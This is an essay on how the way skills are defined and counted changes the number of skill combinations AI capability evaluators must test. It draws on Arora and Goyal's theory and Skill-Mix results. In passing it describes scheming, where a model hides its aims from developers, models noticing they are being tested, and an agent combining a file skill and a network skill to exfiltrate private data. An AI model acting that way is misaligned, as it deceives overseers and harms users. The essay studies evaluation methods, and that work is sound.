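# How the definition of a skill changes the number of combinations AI capability testers face

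## The argument from skill combinations and the two numbers it needs

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test what the model can do. They might check whether it can write working software, break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. After release, users bring many tasks that the testers didn't choose. According to a common argument, testers can never cover all of these tasks, because a model has many skills, a single task draws on several of them at once, and there are so many possible combinations that testers can only try a small fraction. On this argument, some dangerous combination will go untested before release.

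The argument needs two numbers. N is the number of skills the model has, and k is the number of skills that one task uses together. Both depend on what counts as one skill, and people who make the argument often don't say how they decided that. They sometimes use the figure "thousands of skills", which goes back to a 2023 theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, who never list the skills.

### How proponents put it

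*AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), the evaluations chapter of an online textbook from the French research centre CeSIA, notes that many capabilities become a problem in pairs, such as long-term planning together with situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of what it is and whether someone is testing it. It says that each new problematic capability therefore "multiplies the number of test cases needed for comprehensive coverage", and that testers who can run only a tiny fraction of the cases cannot be sure they caught the critical failures.

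*Limitations*, a web version of the same material, uses stronger wording: "This combinatorial complexity makes comprehensive testing fundamentally intractable." Here the combinations are of parts of a larger system, such as a model that can plan, a second model with access to information, and a surrounding system that lets both use external tools. The passage puts the number of interaction patterns in the millions and suggests that exploring 0.001% of them would give little reason for confidence. Neither version gives a value for N or k.

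A more recent statement of the argument concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out actions on a computer. Here a "skill" is a downloadable bundle of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a user who installs one skill that only reads files and another that only accesses the network. Each passes a safety check by itself, but an agent with both could read a private file and send it to a stranger. They write that the exposed surface "scales combinatorially with set size". The 651 skills that passed their individual check form 211,575 pairs.

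Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* that if a model has learned N base skills, the number of sets of k skills grows roughly as the k-th power of N, so even a sizeable training dataset will omit many of them. Their paper is about training, but a sizeable test suite will omit many sets for the same reason.

The other premise, that testers have a limited budget, is easy to support. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and rapidly rising compute costs are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models. *Limitations* also cites an evaluation by Wijk and colleagues in which the human comparison group spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks, or about 81 hours per task.

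The argument assumes that a model has N skills and that a task uses k of them. There are more sets of k skills than any tester can try, so testers leave some untried, and the argument concludes that at least one of these is hazardous. That conclusion does not follow from the number of sets alone, because the odds of missing a hazard also depend on how many sets are hazardous and how testers choose which to try.

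### Counting the combinations

Suppose a list has 100 skills and each task uses four different skills. There are 100 ways to pick the first skill, 99 ways to pick the second, then 98, then 97. Multiplying these gives 94,109,400. But this counts each set of four skills 24 times, once for each order in which they can be picked (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Dividing by 24 gives 3,921,225 combinations.

Mathematicians write this number as C(100,4) and read it as "100 choose 4". In general,

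C(N,k) = N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1) / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. When N is much larger than k, the result is close to N^k / k!. For 100 and 4 this shortcut gives about 4.17 million, some 6% too high.

The count is sensitive to both N and k, especially k. With 100 skills, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three, 3,921,225 sets of four and 75,287,520 sets of five. At four skills per task, doubling N multiplies the count by roughly 2^4, or 16.

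Whether a count exceeds "any test budget" also depends on how much work each test takes. If each of the 3,921,225 combinations needed 81 hours of human work, testing them all would take about 160,000 working years. Wang and colleagues went through all 211,575 of their pairs, because their first check was a program that compared the capabilities of two files without running an agent.

Different versions of the argument also use different formulas. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* claims that each new capability multiplies the number of test cases. This holds if sets of every size count, because N skills then give 2^N sets (including the empty one) and each further skill doubles the total. For 100 skills, the total is about 10^30. The claim does not hold for C(N,k) with k fixed. For example, adding a 101st skill raises the number of four-skill sets from 3,921,225 to 4,082,925, or about 4%.

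A third formula applies when order matters and a skill can recur. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) treats a composite task as a sequence of T steps and counts |H|^T such tasks, where |H| is the number of simple tasks available at each step. A hundred simple tasks in four steps make 100 million sequences, about 25 times the number of unordered sets of four. Summarizing a text and then translating it is a different job from translating it and then summarizing, so this count is better for some purposes. However, it doesn't determine which skills belong on the list.

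### What makes two entries one skill

Counting skills requires a rule of individuation, which says when two performances show the same skill and when they show different ones. The grain of the resulting list is how finely it divides abilities. The need for such a rule follows from a general point that the logician Gottlob Frege made in 1884. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, he held that a statement of number is an assertion about a concept. The same army is four regiments or three thousand soldiers, so "how many?" has no answer until somebody specifies what to count.

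*Limitations* includes an example that, although used there for another purpose, shows how the definition of a skill affects N. Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with so few speakers that the training data probably contained none of it, and the model could then translate a sentence from Kalamang into English. Three testers could describe this performance accurately and still count skills differently. One might classify it as "translation" and add nothing to N. Another might list each language as a separate skill. A third might list "learning a language from reference books", which covers Kalamang and every other obscure language that has a grammar and a dictionary.

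The rule can even determine whether a hazard counts as a combination. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model that gets better at combining skills "might also leave potential holes for AI safety". To illustrate this, they asked a model they had trained on skill combinations for a short text that used email writing, appeal to authority and jargon. It produced a message from a self-described sushi master urging enthusiasts to click a download link. The model could not do this before that training.

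Most of the danger in this apparent three-skill hazard comes from one entry, "email writing". The prompt's definition of that entry already mentions urgent requests for personal information, with a link and an attachment, and its example is a fake security warning from a bank. A tester could therefore have found the danger by testing that entry alone. If the entry had meant ordinary email writing, the hazard would have appeared only when the skills were combined.

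### One list under three changes

The list of 100 skills with four to a task shows how much such choices matter.

Suppose first that somebody splits each skill into ten variants, of which a task needs only one. "Translation" becomes translation into French, into Farsi and so on. N rises to 1,000, but k stays at 4, because a task that needed translation now needs translation into one particular language. C(1000,4) is 41,417,124,750. Around 5% of these sets contain at least two variants of the same skill, which no task would need under the original description. The remaining 39.2 billion is the original number of combinations times 10^4, a factor of ten for each of the four skills.

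Whether this growth is real depends on the model. If it does equally well in all ten languages, a test in one covers the other nine, and the tester still faces only 3.9 million cases. If it does well in French but badly in Farsi, a tester using the coarser list would miss the difference.

Splitting each skill into two components has a different effect, because a task needs both components together. Translation, for example, might become understanding the source sentence and composing the target sentence. N doubles to 200, but k also doubles, since a task that used four skills now uses eight components. C(200,8) is 55,098,996,177,225, or about 5.5 × 10^13. Most of the increase comes from the change in k. If N were 200 and k were still four, the count would be about 65 million. Raising k to eight multiplies that by about 850,000.

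If the two components of a skill always occurred together, only 3,921,225 of these sets (one in 14 million) would match a combination on the original list. The rest would contain half of one skill and half of another, and correspond to no task. In practice, a task sometimes needs only one component. Somebody may need a French email understood but not need a reply written in French, for example, so some of the additional sets do correspond to tasks. The formula counts all of them, although the quantity that do can only be found by looking at the tasks themselves.

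Duplicate entries, which name the same skill in different words, also raise the count. If the 100 entries are 50 skills listed twice each, under names such as "summarize a document" and "condense a text", then C(50,4) gives 230,300 combinations, a seventeenth of the original figure. In general, if duplicates inflate N by a factor of r, merging them divides the count by about r^k. At four skills to a task, a list with 20% too many entries roughly doubles the number of combinations.

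| List | N | k | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 4 | 3,921,225 |
| Each skill split into ten variants | 1,000 | 4 | 41,417,124,750 |
| Each skill split into two components | 200 | 8 | 55,098,996,177,225 |
| Each pair of duplicates merged | 50 | 4 | 230,300 |

The model is the same in every row. A tester who has tried 39 combinations of four skills has covered 0.001% of the combinations in the original list, the fraction that *Limitations* warns about. The same 39 tests cover about a billionth of the total when skills are split into variants, and up to 0.017% when duplicates are merged. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the rule used to list the skills.

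### Three questions for any count

N may come from a list someone has written, the number of files in a registry, or a theorist's assumption. In other cases, nobody may know N. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. That is a good reason for caution about untested capabilities, even if skills never combine. But it doesn't support any particular large number, because C(N,k) is unknown when N is unknown.

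Wang and colleagues set k, the number of skills in a combination, at two by studying pairs, although a user can install many more skills. The textbook's worked examples also involve few capabilities. Apart from pairs, it gives the example of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, and says this needs deception, situational awareness and long-term planning together. These capabilities are very broad, and a list of ten like them would yield 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, few enough for a tester to work through. Reaching billions of combinations would require much more narrowly defined skills, a larger k, or both.

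Here, compositional redundancy means the degree to which a tester can predict results on some combinations from results on other combinations or on single skills. CFG points out that a model which does not lie in a hundred tests has shown only that it does not lie in those hundred situations. This is logically correct, but testers rarely want certainty, and CFG grants that the hundred results might lead someone to think lying unlikely. Zhao and colleagues give some reason to expect redundancy, because a model that handles combinations absent from its training data has presumably learned something general about combining skills. The file reader and the network tool give a reason to doubt it, since each looks safe alone, although a simple rule about reading and sending was enough to flag the pair. A tester with the original list would need only 100 tests if single-skill results predicted everything,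 but would have to try all 3,921,225 combinations if no result predicted any other.

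## Arora and Goyal's theory, where the skills are never listed

The phrase "thousands of skills" comes from *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023). Arora and Goyal wanted to explain why language models gain many new abilities at roughly the same time when developers make them larger and train them on more text. They started from scaling laws instead of analyzing the training process. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that describe how a model's error in predicting the next word falls as the model and its training data grow.

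### How the theory links skills to texts

Arora and Goyal's skill graph has two rows of points. Each point in the top row is a piece of text, between a paragraph and a few pages long, and each point in the bottom row is a skill. A line joins a text to a skill if understanding the text requires that skill. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councilmen, permits and demonstrators.

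The theory assumes that every text needs exactly k skills, drawn independently and at random from the full set of skills. Some skills can be more likely to be drawn than others. An unknown process turns the k skills into a text, and another adds multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?" A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on these questions, averaged over texts that need the skill. Its competence on a pair of skills is the same average over texts that need both.

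When a model gets a text wrong, Arora and Goyal count the mistake against every skill and every combination of skills in that text. A mistake on a text with five skills therefore counts against all five skills and all ten pairs, even if only one skill was at fault. This understates the model's competence, but it lets Arora and Goyal avoid defining what a skill is or what it means to combine two.

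Their Theorem 8 limits how far mistakes can pile up on particular skills. Suppose the model makes mistakes on a share θ of the texts. Then at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of no more than βθ, for any α and β (with β > 1 and αβ < 1) that satisfy

H(θ) + kθ [H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). Here α is the share of skills that the guarantee leaves out, and β is how many times worse than average the other skills can be.

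For example, if a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills, the inequality with α set to 0.2 guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of no more than about 31%. This is true wherever the mistakes fall, because the random draw stops them from concentrating on many skills at once. Only about 1% of texts take five or more of their eight skills from any given fifth of the list of skills.

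### Why a tenfold scale-up gives pairs

Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, increasing both training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tenfold roughly halves the avoidable part of the prediction error. They assume that mistakes on the questions fall in proportion, so the model in the example now gets 5% of texts wrong.

The next step joins the texts at random in pairs. At most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each uses 16 skills, which form eight pairs. If each pair counts as a single composite skill, the numbers are the same as before the scale-up, with eight skills to a text and mistakes on 10% of texts. The inequality therefore gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills, that at least 80% of them have an error rate of no more than about 31%. A second tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and a third extends it to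 sets of eight. A real model could do better than these lower bounds.

### What the paper says about N

Arora and Goyal write that "Scholars have discovered and named thousands of skills", and that well-trained models have undoubtedly found many more that have no names. They give no list, no source for the figure and no rule for deciding when two skills are the same. Elsewhere they suppose that there are tens of thousands of skills, combined four at a time, and in one calculation they assume exactly 10,000, which would make about 416 trillion sets of four.

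They regard the lack of a list as an advantage. Their framework, they say, is "agnostic about what 'skills' and 'text' are", so it could also apply to code, images or mathematics. (The theory later inspired Skill-Mix, an evaluation that does name its skills, 101 of them.)

In the example about the councilmen, knowing what a permit is counts as a skill. If every piece of world knowledge counts as one, the list of skills is at least as long as an encyclopedia. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) builds on Arora and Goyal's theory and repeats its doubling result, but limits skills to procedures such as arithmetic or logical reasoning and excludes facts. Under that rule, the sentence about the councilmen might need two skills, compared with at least five under Arora and Goyal's reading.

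Even with N fixed, people count combinations differently. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* illustrates the theory with 1,000 skills taken four at a time and gives about a trillion combinations, which is 1,000 to the fourth power, the number of ordered sequences. There are about 41 billion unordered sets.

### Which changes to the list alter the result

N, the number of skills, does not appear in the inequality. The proof counts the ways of choosing a bad set of texts and a bad set of skills, and because texts far outnumber skills, the choice of skills adds almost nothing. The guarantee is therefore the same for ten thousand skills as for ten million, as long as there are still many more texts than skills.

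Theorem 14 extends the result to skills that occur with different frequencies. Its proof replaces each skill with identical copies in proportion to how often texts require it. If texts require pronoun resolution ten times as often as irony, pronoun resolution becomes ten points in the graph and irony remains one. Drawing evenly from these eleven points has the same effect as drawing unevenly from the two skills. The copying raises N from two to eleven without changing the model or the guarantee.

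Splitting a skill into variants works the same way mathematically, and the guarantee still covers 80% of the list, weighted by how often texts need each entry. But two differences matter to a tester. Arora and Goyal note that a model is by definition equally competent on all copies of a skill, whereas it may be much better at some variants than at others. The guarantee can still hold if the weak variants are in the remaining 20%. The guarantee can also leave out more combinations when the list is longer. With 100 equally common skills, it can leave out 990 of the 4,950 pairs. If each skill has ten variants, it can leave out 99,900 of 499,500.

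Two versions of the same narrow operation can behave very differently when combined with other operations. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers trained small blocks of numbers that, when placed in front of a model's input, made it carry out one operation on a string of digits, such as shifting them left. They trained some blocks to work next to particular partners, then replaced the partners with blocks that had learned the same operations separately. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy on the combined task fell from 98.0% to 12.7% on one small model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on another. This doesn't affect Theorem 14, whose copies are identical by construction, but somebody who listed skills by operation would give both versions a single entry.

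Splitting skills into components changes the result because the inequality includes k, the number of skills in a text. If each of the eight skills in a text becomes two parts, k rises to 16, and the error rate guaranteed for 80% of skills drops from about 31% to about 24%, even though the model has not improved. If the two parts always occur together, each has the same error rate as the original skill. The 24% figure assumes 16 independent draws when there were only eight, so the theorem no longer applies.

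Arora and Goyal predict that more complex text teaches skills more effectively. They treat a higher k as a sign of complexity, with college texts above primary-school ones. A finer list of skills raises k for every text, so comparing k between the two kinds of text makes sense only with the same list for both.

### Unseen in training and untested before release

Arora and Goyal use the large number of combinations to argue against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat what was in their training data. If a model is competent on even 10% of the combinations, and the data could contain only a far smaller share, the model must have learned some that it never saw. In their example, a model trained on ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) can handle most of the about 2.5 × 10^27 possible sets of eight skills from a list of 10,000. *Emergence of Complex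 Skills in LLMs* (Arora, 2023) uses the large count for the same purpose, and *Parrots No More* (Markus' Academy, 2025) summarizes a later talk in which Arora again said that models combine skills in new ways.

This argument needs a large N. Suppose that the ten trillion tokens form ten billion texts of 1,000 tokens, and that each text uses four skills. 100 skills form only 3.9 million sets of four, so the data could contain each set about 2,550 times. At about 700 skills, there are as many sets as texts. With 10,000 skills, the data could contain at most one set in 42,000. The skills must also be meaningfully different. If the list has one entry per language, translating ironic text into French is a new combination for a model that has seen such text translated into Spanish but never into French, but doing it would be weak evidence of the model's ability to combine skills.

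The testing argument in *Limitations* and elsewhere compares the number of combinations with a test budget. A test budget is much smaller than a training dataset, so the argument works with far fewer than "thousands of skills". Just 24 skills form 10,626 sets of four, already too many for a tester who can run only 10,000 tests. The argument does, however, depend on low compositional redundancy.

The theory doesn't provide that. If anything it suggests the reverse, since it derives a guarantee for most pairs from the model's overall error rate. But I'd be wrong to call this reassuring for

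 a tester, because the guarantee sets a minimum level of ability, and somebody checking for dangerous abilities needs a maximum. It also applies only to text like the training data, and doesn't identify the combinations it leaves out. In one respect the theory does support the worry about testing. If models learn combinations that were never in their training data, developers can't rule out an ability by searching the data for it.

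### Later theories with levels of skills

In the original skill graph, no skill depends on another. Later theories add prerequisites, and in some of them N matters again.

Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, describe a simple learner that picks up a skill from a text only if it already knows all the other skills in that text. Each new skill makes more texts usable, so learning can cascade once the ratio of texts to skills passes a threshold. The threshold is about 1.5 when texts need four skills on average and about 2.5 when they need five. At five skills per text, a list of 10,000 skills requires about 25,000 texts, and splitting each skill into ten variants raises that to 250,000. Splitting skills into components also makes learning harder, because each text then contains more unfamiliar parts, whereas the same change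 appeared to help in Arora and Goyal's inequality. Liao and colleagues also consider a two-level version in which a learner needs some basic skills before it can acquire a specialized one.

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, allow many levels of skills. A model acquires an advanced skill only after learning its prerequisites on the level below. They also assume that combining skills is transitive. If enough training texts pair irony with metaphor, and enough pair metaphor with rhyme, the model can pair irony with rhyme. Their example has 100 levels of 1,000 skills each, and they do not list these skills either.

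Under the transitivity assumption, many skill pairs are redundant. A level with 1,000 skills has 499,500 possible pairs, but about 2,500 randomly placed links, or 0.5% of the pairs, would connect 99% of the skills into one group. The model could then combine any two skills in that group. The theory assumes transitivity, and whether real models work this way is an empirical question.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extends this approach to models that reason before answering, and represents that reasoning as a search through the skill graph. Success then depends partly on how much computation the model uses, so a test that allows little computation could miss combinations that the same model would manage with more.

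### Do skills occur and combine as the theory assumes?

Real tasks don't seem to draw their skills independently. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, write that model capabilities "are not independent", because complex skills build on simpler ones and some skills often occur together. A few combinations are common and a very large number are rare, but C(N,k) gives them all equal weight.

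Wei and colleagues also argue that combinations of closely related skills tend to be redundant as training data. They compared models trained on 4,000 examples whose skills came from different but related areas with models trained on 4,000 examples built from random skill pairs. The first set produced higher scores on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, for all three models they tried. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, for instance, scored 36.3 against 30.8. This shows that some combinations are more useful for training than others. It seems plausible that some are also more useful for testing, but the experiment didn't measure that.

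*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of redundancy. The researchers tracked nine models' performance during training on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. Models mostly learned the composite tasks after their components. The researchers could also predict a model's progress on a composite task without testing it, using the model's internal representations and its progress on other tasks. These predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model.

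The digit experiments in *When Skills Fail to Compose* suggest the opposite. When the researchers put two separately trained blocks into a single call to the model, average accuracy was at most 7.6% across the digit and record-editing tasks. When they ran the same two skills in separate calls and passed the first result to the second call, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. A tester who had only single-skill results would have badly overestimated what the model could do in one call.

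How the models acquired their skills may explain much of the difference. Liu and Sun's models learned everything together from ordinary training data, as Arora and Goyal's theory supposes, while the digit blocks had never been trained together. When the researchers combined those blocks with operations present during their training, median accuracy was 100%.

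## Skill-Mix and its 101 named language skills

Arora and Goyal could leave skills unnamed because their theory never requires anyone to demonstrate one, but anyone who writes a test has to name the skills it covers. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which Arora and Goyal co-wrote, lists 101 language skills and measures how many of them a model can combine at once.

### One short text, several skills

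For each question, the evaluator picks a number k, then randomly draws k skills and one of 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping or the Ottoman Empire. The model receives a definition and an example of each skill. It has to write a passage on the topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences, and it gets one chance to improve its first attempt.

One draw combined the topic of dueling with four skills: self-serving bias, metaphor, common-knowledge physics and statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is usually true to a particular case). The answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, began with "My victory in this dance with steel is as certain as an object's fall", which covers the metaphor and the physics. The syllogism was that a renowned duelist must be nimble because most are, and the self-serving bias was an excuse that any defeat would be due to uneven ground. Yu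 and colleagues took more than seven minutes per question on average when they tried the four-skill version themselves.

GPT-4 also graded the passages, giving one point for each skill, one for staying on topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the length limit. The model under test wrote three passages for each draw, GPT-4 graded each three times, and the majority decided each point. The main score is the share of draws in which at least one of the three passages earned full marks, so it is higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

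Graders also need a rule for telling one skill from another, because they have to decide whether a passage shows a given skill. On this list, a "complex question" is one with a hidden assumption, such as "Why are you lying to me?" In early trials, the second grader, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, gave the point for a question that was complex only in the everyday sense. Adding definitions to the grading instructions helped, but on sets of five skills, GPT-4's answers still got full marks in 36% of draws when GPT-4 graded them and 63% when LLaMA-2 did. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged GPT-4 the more reliable grader. Human graders didn't provide a clear standard either, since five language researchers who graded the same five answers differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average.

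### What earned a place on the list

Yu and colleagues began with a longer list of skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric, pragmatics (how context affects meaning) and theory of mind (how people understand other minds), and added literary devices from Wikipedia. Each skill needed a Wikipedia entry or listing, so that it would appear in every model's training data, and a definition that an average college student could understand.

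They then removed skills so common that a model might show them by accident. One was pied piping, the grammatical pattern in which "house" moves to the front with "which" in "Which house did she buy?" They also removed skills that were hard to combine with others, such as situational irony (their example was a firehouse burning down), skills too specialised to fit most topics, and skills that even a human grader would struggle to recognise.

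These filters suit a test of combining skills, but they mean that 101 is not an estimate of how many skills a model has. Grammar and spelling are not on the list, although every answer needs them. The number k also has a narrower meaning. Arora and Goyal would count knowing what a duel is as one of the skills behind the passage about dueling, whereas Skill-Mix treats it as part of the topic. If the 100 topics counted as skills, a four-skill question would use five skills from a list of 201. The formula would then give 2.6 billion combinations, but the test can produce only 408 million because each question has exactly one topic.

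### Are they 101 different skills?

Only ten of the 101 entries are public. Yu and colleagues withheld the rest so that developers could not train models for the test. The conference version, *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), shows that training the smallest LLaMA-2 model on 878 good answers from GPT-4 raised its score on pairs of skills from 5% to 31%, slightly above the 28% of a model ten times its size. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the list for duplicates.

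Two of the ten public skills, statistical syllogism and the fallacy of accident, overlap by definition. The list defines the fallacy as an error "occurring in a statistical syllogism" when somebody ignores an exception to a rule of thumb, so any passage that shows the fallacy also shows the syllogism. This is one of the 45 pairs that the ten public skills form. At the same rate, roughly 112 of the 5,050 pairs on the full list would overlap, although ten skills are too few for a reliable estimate.

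*Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) uses only the rhetorical and literary skills from Skill-Mix in its experiments, on the grounds that the other categories overlap more, and gives logical and rhetorical skills as the main example. If ten of the 101 skills were duplicates of others, removing them would leave 91 skills and 2,672,670 sets of four, about a third fewer sets than the full list gives.

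Evidence also suggests that some similar-looking entries are separate skills. Modus ponens ("If P then Q. P. Hence Q.") and statistical syllogism are both forms of argument that a coarser list might combine. *Skill Neologisms* trained a small Llama model on one or the other, using 300 examples and three training methods. Each method gave high accuracy on the skill it targeted but not on the other. If two skills are different whenever learning one fails to teach the other, these two should be listed separately, at least for that model.

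### The real counts

The introduction to *SKILL-MIX* illustrates the growth in combinations with a list of 1,000 skills, which gives about 41 billion sets of four. The test's actual list of 101 skills gives 4,082,925, about a ten-thousandth as many. Yu and colleagues do not claim that the larger figure describes their test, and they say that even 100 skills are enough for their argument about training data. But a reader who remembers only the introduction would greatly overestimate the number of combinations the evaluators faced.

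Yu and colleagues later removed the most common skills from the list. Arora and Goyal's theory implies that models improve fastest on the skills that occur most often in training data, so including these skills should make the test easier. To find them, Yu and colleagues sampled passages from RedPajama, a public training dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, and asked GPT-4 which skills the passages showed. They removed the 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of passages. The remaining 84 skills form 1,929,501 sets of four, less than half as many as the original 101.

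What this filter removes depends on how finely the list divides skills. If metaphor appeared in 8% of passages, it would fail the 5% test. Splitting it into extended and brief metaphors, each in 4% of passages, would keep both on the list. Merging two skills that each appear in 3% of passages could push both off it.

### Why 100 draws are enough for an average

Yu and colleagues tested most models on 100 random draws for each value of k. At k = 4, those draws cover about one in 41,000 of the possible skill sets. They still give a fair estimate of the average score, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

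If a model succeeds on a share p of all combinations, and an evaluator tries n of them at random, the standard error of the result (its typical distance from p) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The number of combinations does not appear in this formula. GPT-4 scored 52% on sets of four, so with 100 draws the standard error is about five percentage points, and the true average probably lies between 42% and 62%. That range would be the same with 41 billion sets. Never repeating a set would reduce the error, but only by 1% even for the 5,050 pairs. Narrowing the margin from ten points to three would take about 1,000 draws, almost regardless of the length of the list.

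The formula accounts only for chance in which sets are drawn. It assumes that the grader is right, but the gap between 36% and 63% on sets of five shows that changing the grader can matter more than chance. An average also doesn't show which sets fail, and 100 draws would probably miss a hazard that occurs in only a few sets.

GPT-4's score on one list of skills does not always carry over to another. Yu and colleagues also tested it on the ten public skills alone, which form 210 sets of four and 252 sets of five. It scored 70% on sets of three, close to its 68% on the full list, but 13% on sets of five, against 36% on the full list. Yu and colleagues describe the results for the two lists as very close, which does not fit the scores for sets of five.

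### GPT-4's scores in 2023

The table gives the number of sets at each k and how often GPT-4 earned full marks. Models sometimes named a skill in their answer instead of only showing it, as when one described a duelist who clutches a sword "like a red herring in a debate". A stricter version of the grading gave such answers no point for the named skill. The scores for 84 skills all use the stricter grading, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns.

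| k | Sets from 101 skills | Sets from 84 skills | 101 skills | 101 skills, stricter grading | 84 skills, stricter grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 3,486 | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| 3 | 166,650 | 95,284 | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| 4 | 4,082,925 | 1,929,501 | 52% | 45% | 48% |
| 5 | 79,208,745 | 30,872,016 | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| 6 | 1,267,339,920 | 406,481,544 | 29% | 19% | 8% |

Removing the frequent skills made little difference to GPT-4's scores on sets of up to four skills but cut them by half or more on sets of five and six. Chance may explain part of that drop. Yu and colleagues say they based the 84-skill scores only on combinations without frequent skills. If they selected these from the original 100 draws, about 39 would remain at k = 5 and 32 at k = 6, and the scores of 12% and 8% would represent about five and three successes.

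Other models of the time did much worse. Under the stricter grading with all 101 skills, GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 43% on pairs to 10% on sets of three and 1% on sets of four. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat fell from 25% to 1% to zero. These models' results on larger sets had a great deal of compositional redundancy, because nearly all of them were failures. A tester who had seen LLaMA-2's results on sets of three could have predicted its results on almost all of the four million sets of four.

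GPT-4 was less predictable. If its success on each skill were independent of the others, its 94% on pairs would imply a success rate of about 97% per skill, and therefore 83% on sets of six. It scored 29%. A tester who extrapolated from single skills or pairs would have overestimated GPT-4's ability on larger sets.

These scores describe a model from early 2023. There seem to be no published Skill-Mix results for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, and later researchers have mostly used the test to study training methods. Zhao and colleagues found that training small models on single skills and pairs improved their scores on larger sets. In 2026, *Skill Neologisms* tested a model with only three billion parameters. GPT-5 wrote the model's training examples, which combined up to three skills, and graded its answers. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5 for a task that most models failed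 in 2023, but this doesn't show how many skills GPT-5 or its successors can combine.

### Did GPT-4 produce combinations it had never seen?

Because Skill-Mix uses a named list of skills, Yu and colleagues could use numbers to test Arora and Goyal's argument that models learn skill combinations that are absent from their training data. They estimated how often a given set of k skills and a topic should appear together in the training data, and compared this estimate with GPT-4's score.

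Skill-Mix needed three quantities. To estimate the average frequency of a skill, it took more than 2,000 three-sentence passages from RedPajama, picked a random skill for each, and asked GPT-4 whether the passage showed that skill, repeating the question 25 times. With the 17 frequent skills removed, the average frequency was at most 0.0144, or about one passage in 70, with 95% confidence. The same method gave a topic frequency of at most 0.0022. Skill-Mix put the number of sentences in the dataset at no more than 5 × 10^10.

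If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that show one particular set of k skills on one particular topic is at most

0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10

For k = 5 this comes to about 0.068, so at most 6.8% of the combinations can be in the data. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of them. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in the data, the other 5.2 percentage points, or 43% of its successes, would be new combinations. For k = 6 the bound is about 0.001 and the score was 8%, so about 99% of the successes would be new.

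Skill-Mix requires more than a third of the successes to be new, so the score must exceed one and a half times the bound, which is 10.2% at k = 5 and 0.15% at k = 6. GPT-4 met this criterion at both values of k. At k = 4 the bound is 4.7, meaning that the data could contain each combination almost five times, so the calculation cannot show that any of the successes are new.

The result at k = 5 is fragile. GPT-4's 12% is less than one standard error above the required 10.2%, even if all 100 draws counted. GPT-4 could also use four sentences at k = 5, while the frequencies come from three-sentence passages. If frequencies rise in proportion to length, the requirement becomes about 57%. OpenAI has also never published GPT-4's training data, and a dataset twice the size of RedPajama would double the requirement. The result at k = 6 is much more robust. GPT-4's score was 54 times the requirement,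 and it would still pass after a similar adjustment for length or with a dataset ten times the size of RedPajama.

Independence is harder to assess, and Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs because checking larger sets takes too much computation. A small departure from independence among pairs can become a large one among sets of six. Suppose the listed skills never appeared in a fifth of all passages, such as tables and product listings, and occurred independently in the rest. Each pair would then be only 25% more common than calculated, but each set of five would be 2.4 times as common and each set of six three times as common. GPT-4 would fail the criterion at k = 5 but still pass it easily at k = 6.

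### The same calculation on a coarser or finer list

The number of skills, N, cancels out of the criterion, as it did in Arora and Goyal's inequality. A longer list increases the number of combinations in the data and the number GPT-4 can produce by the same proportion. The definition of a skill still affects the result because it determines how often each skill occurs.

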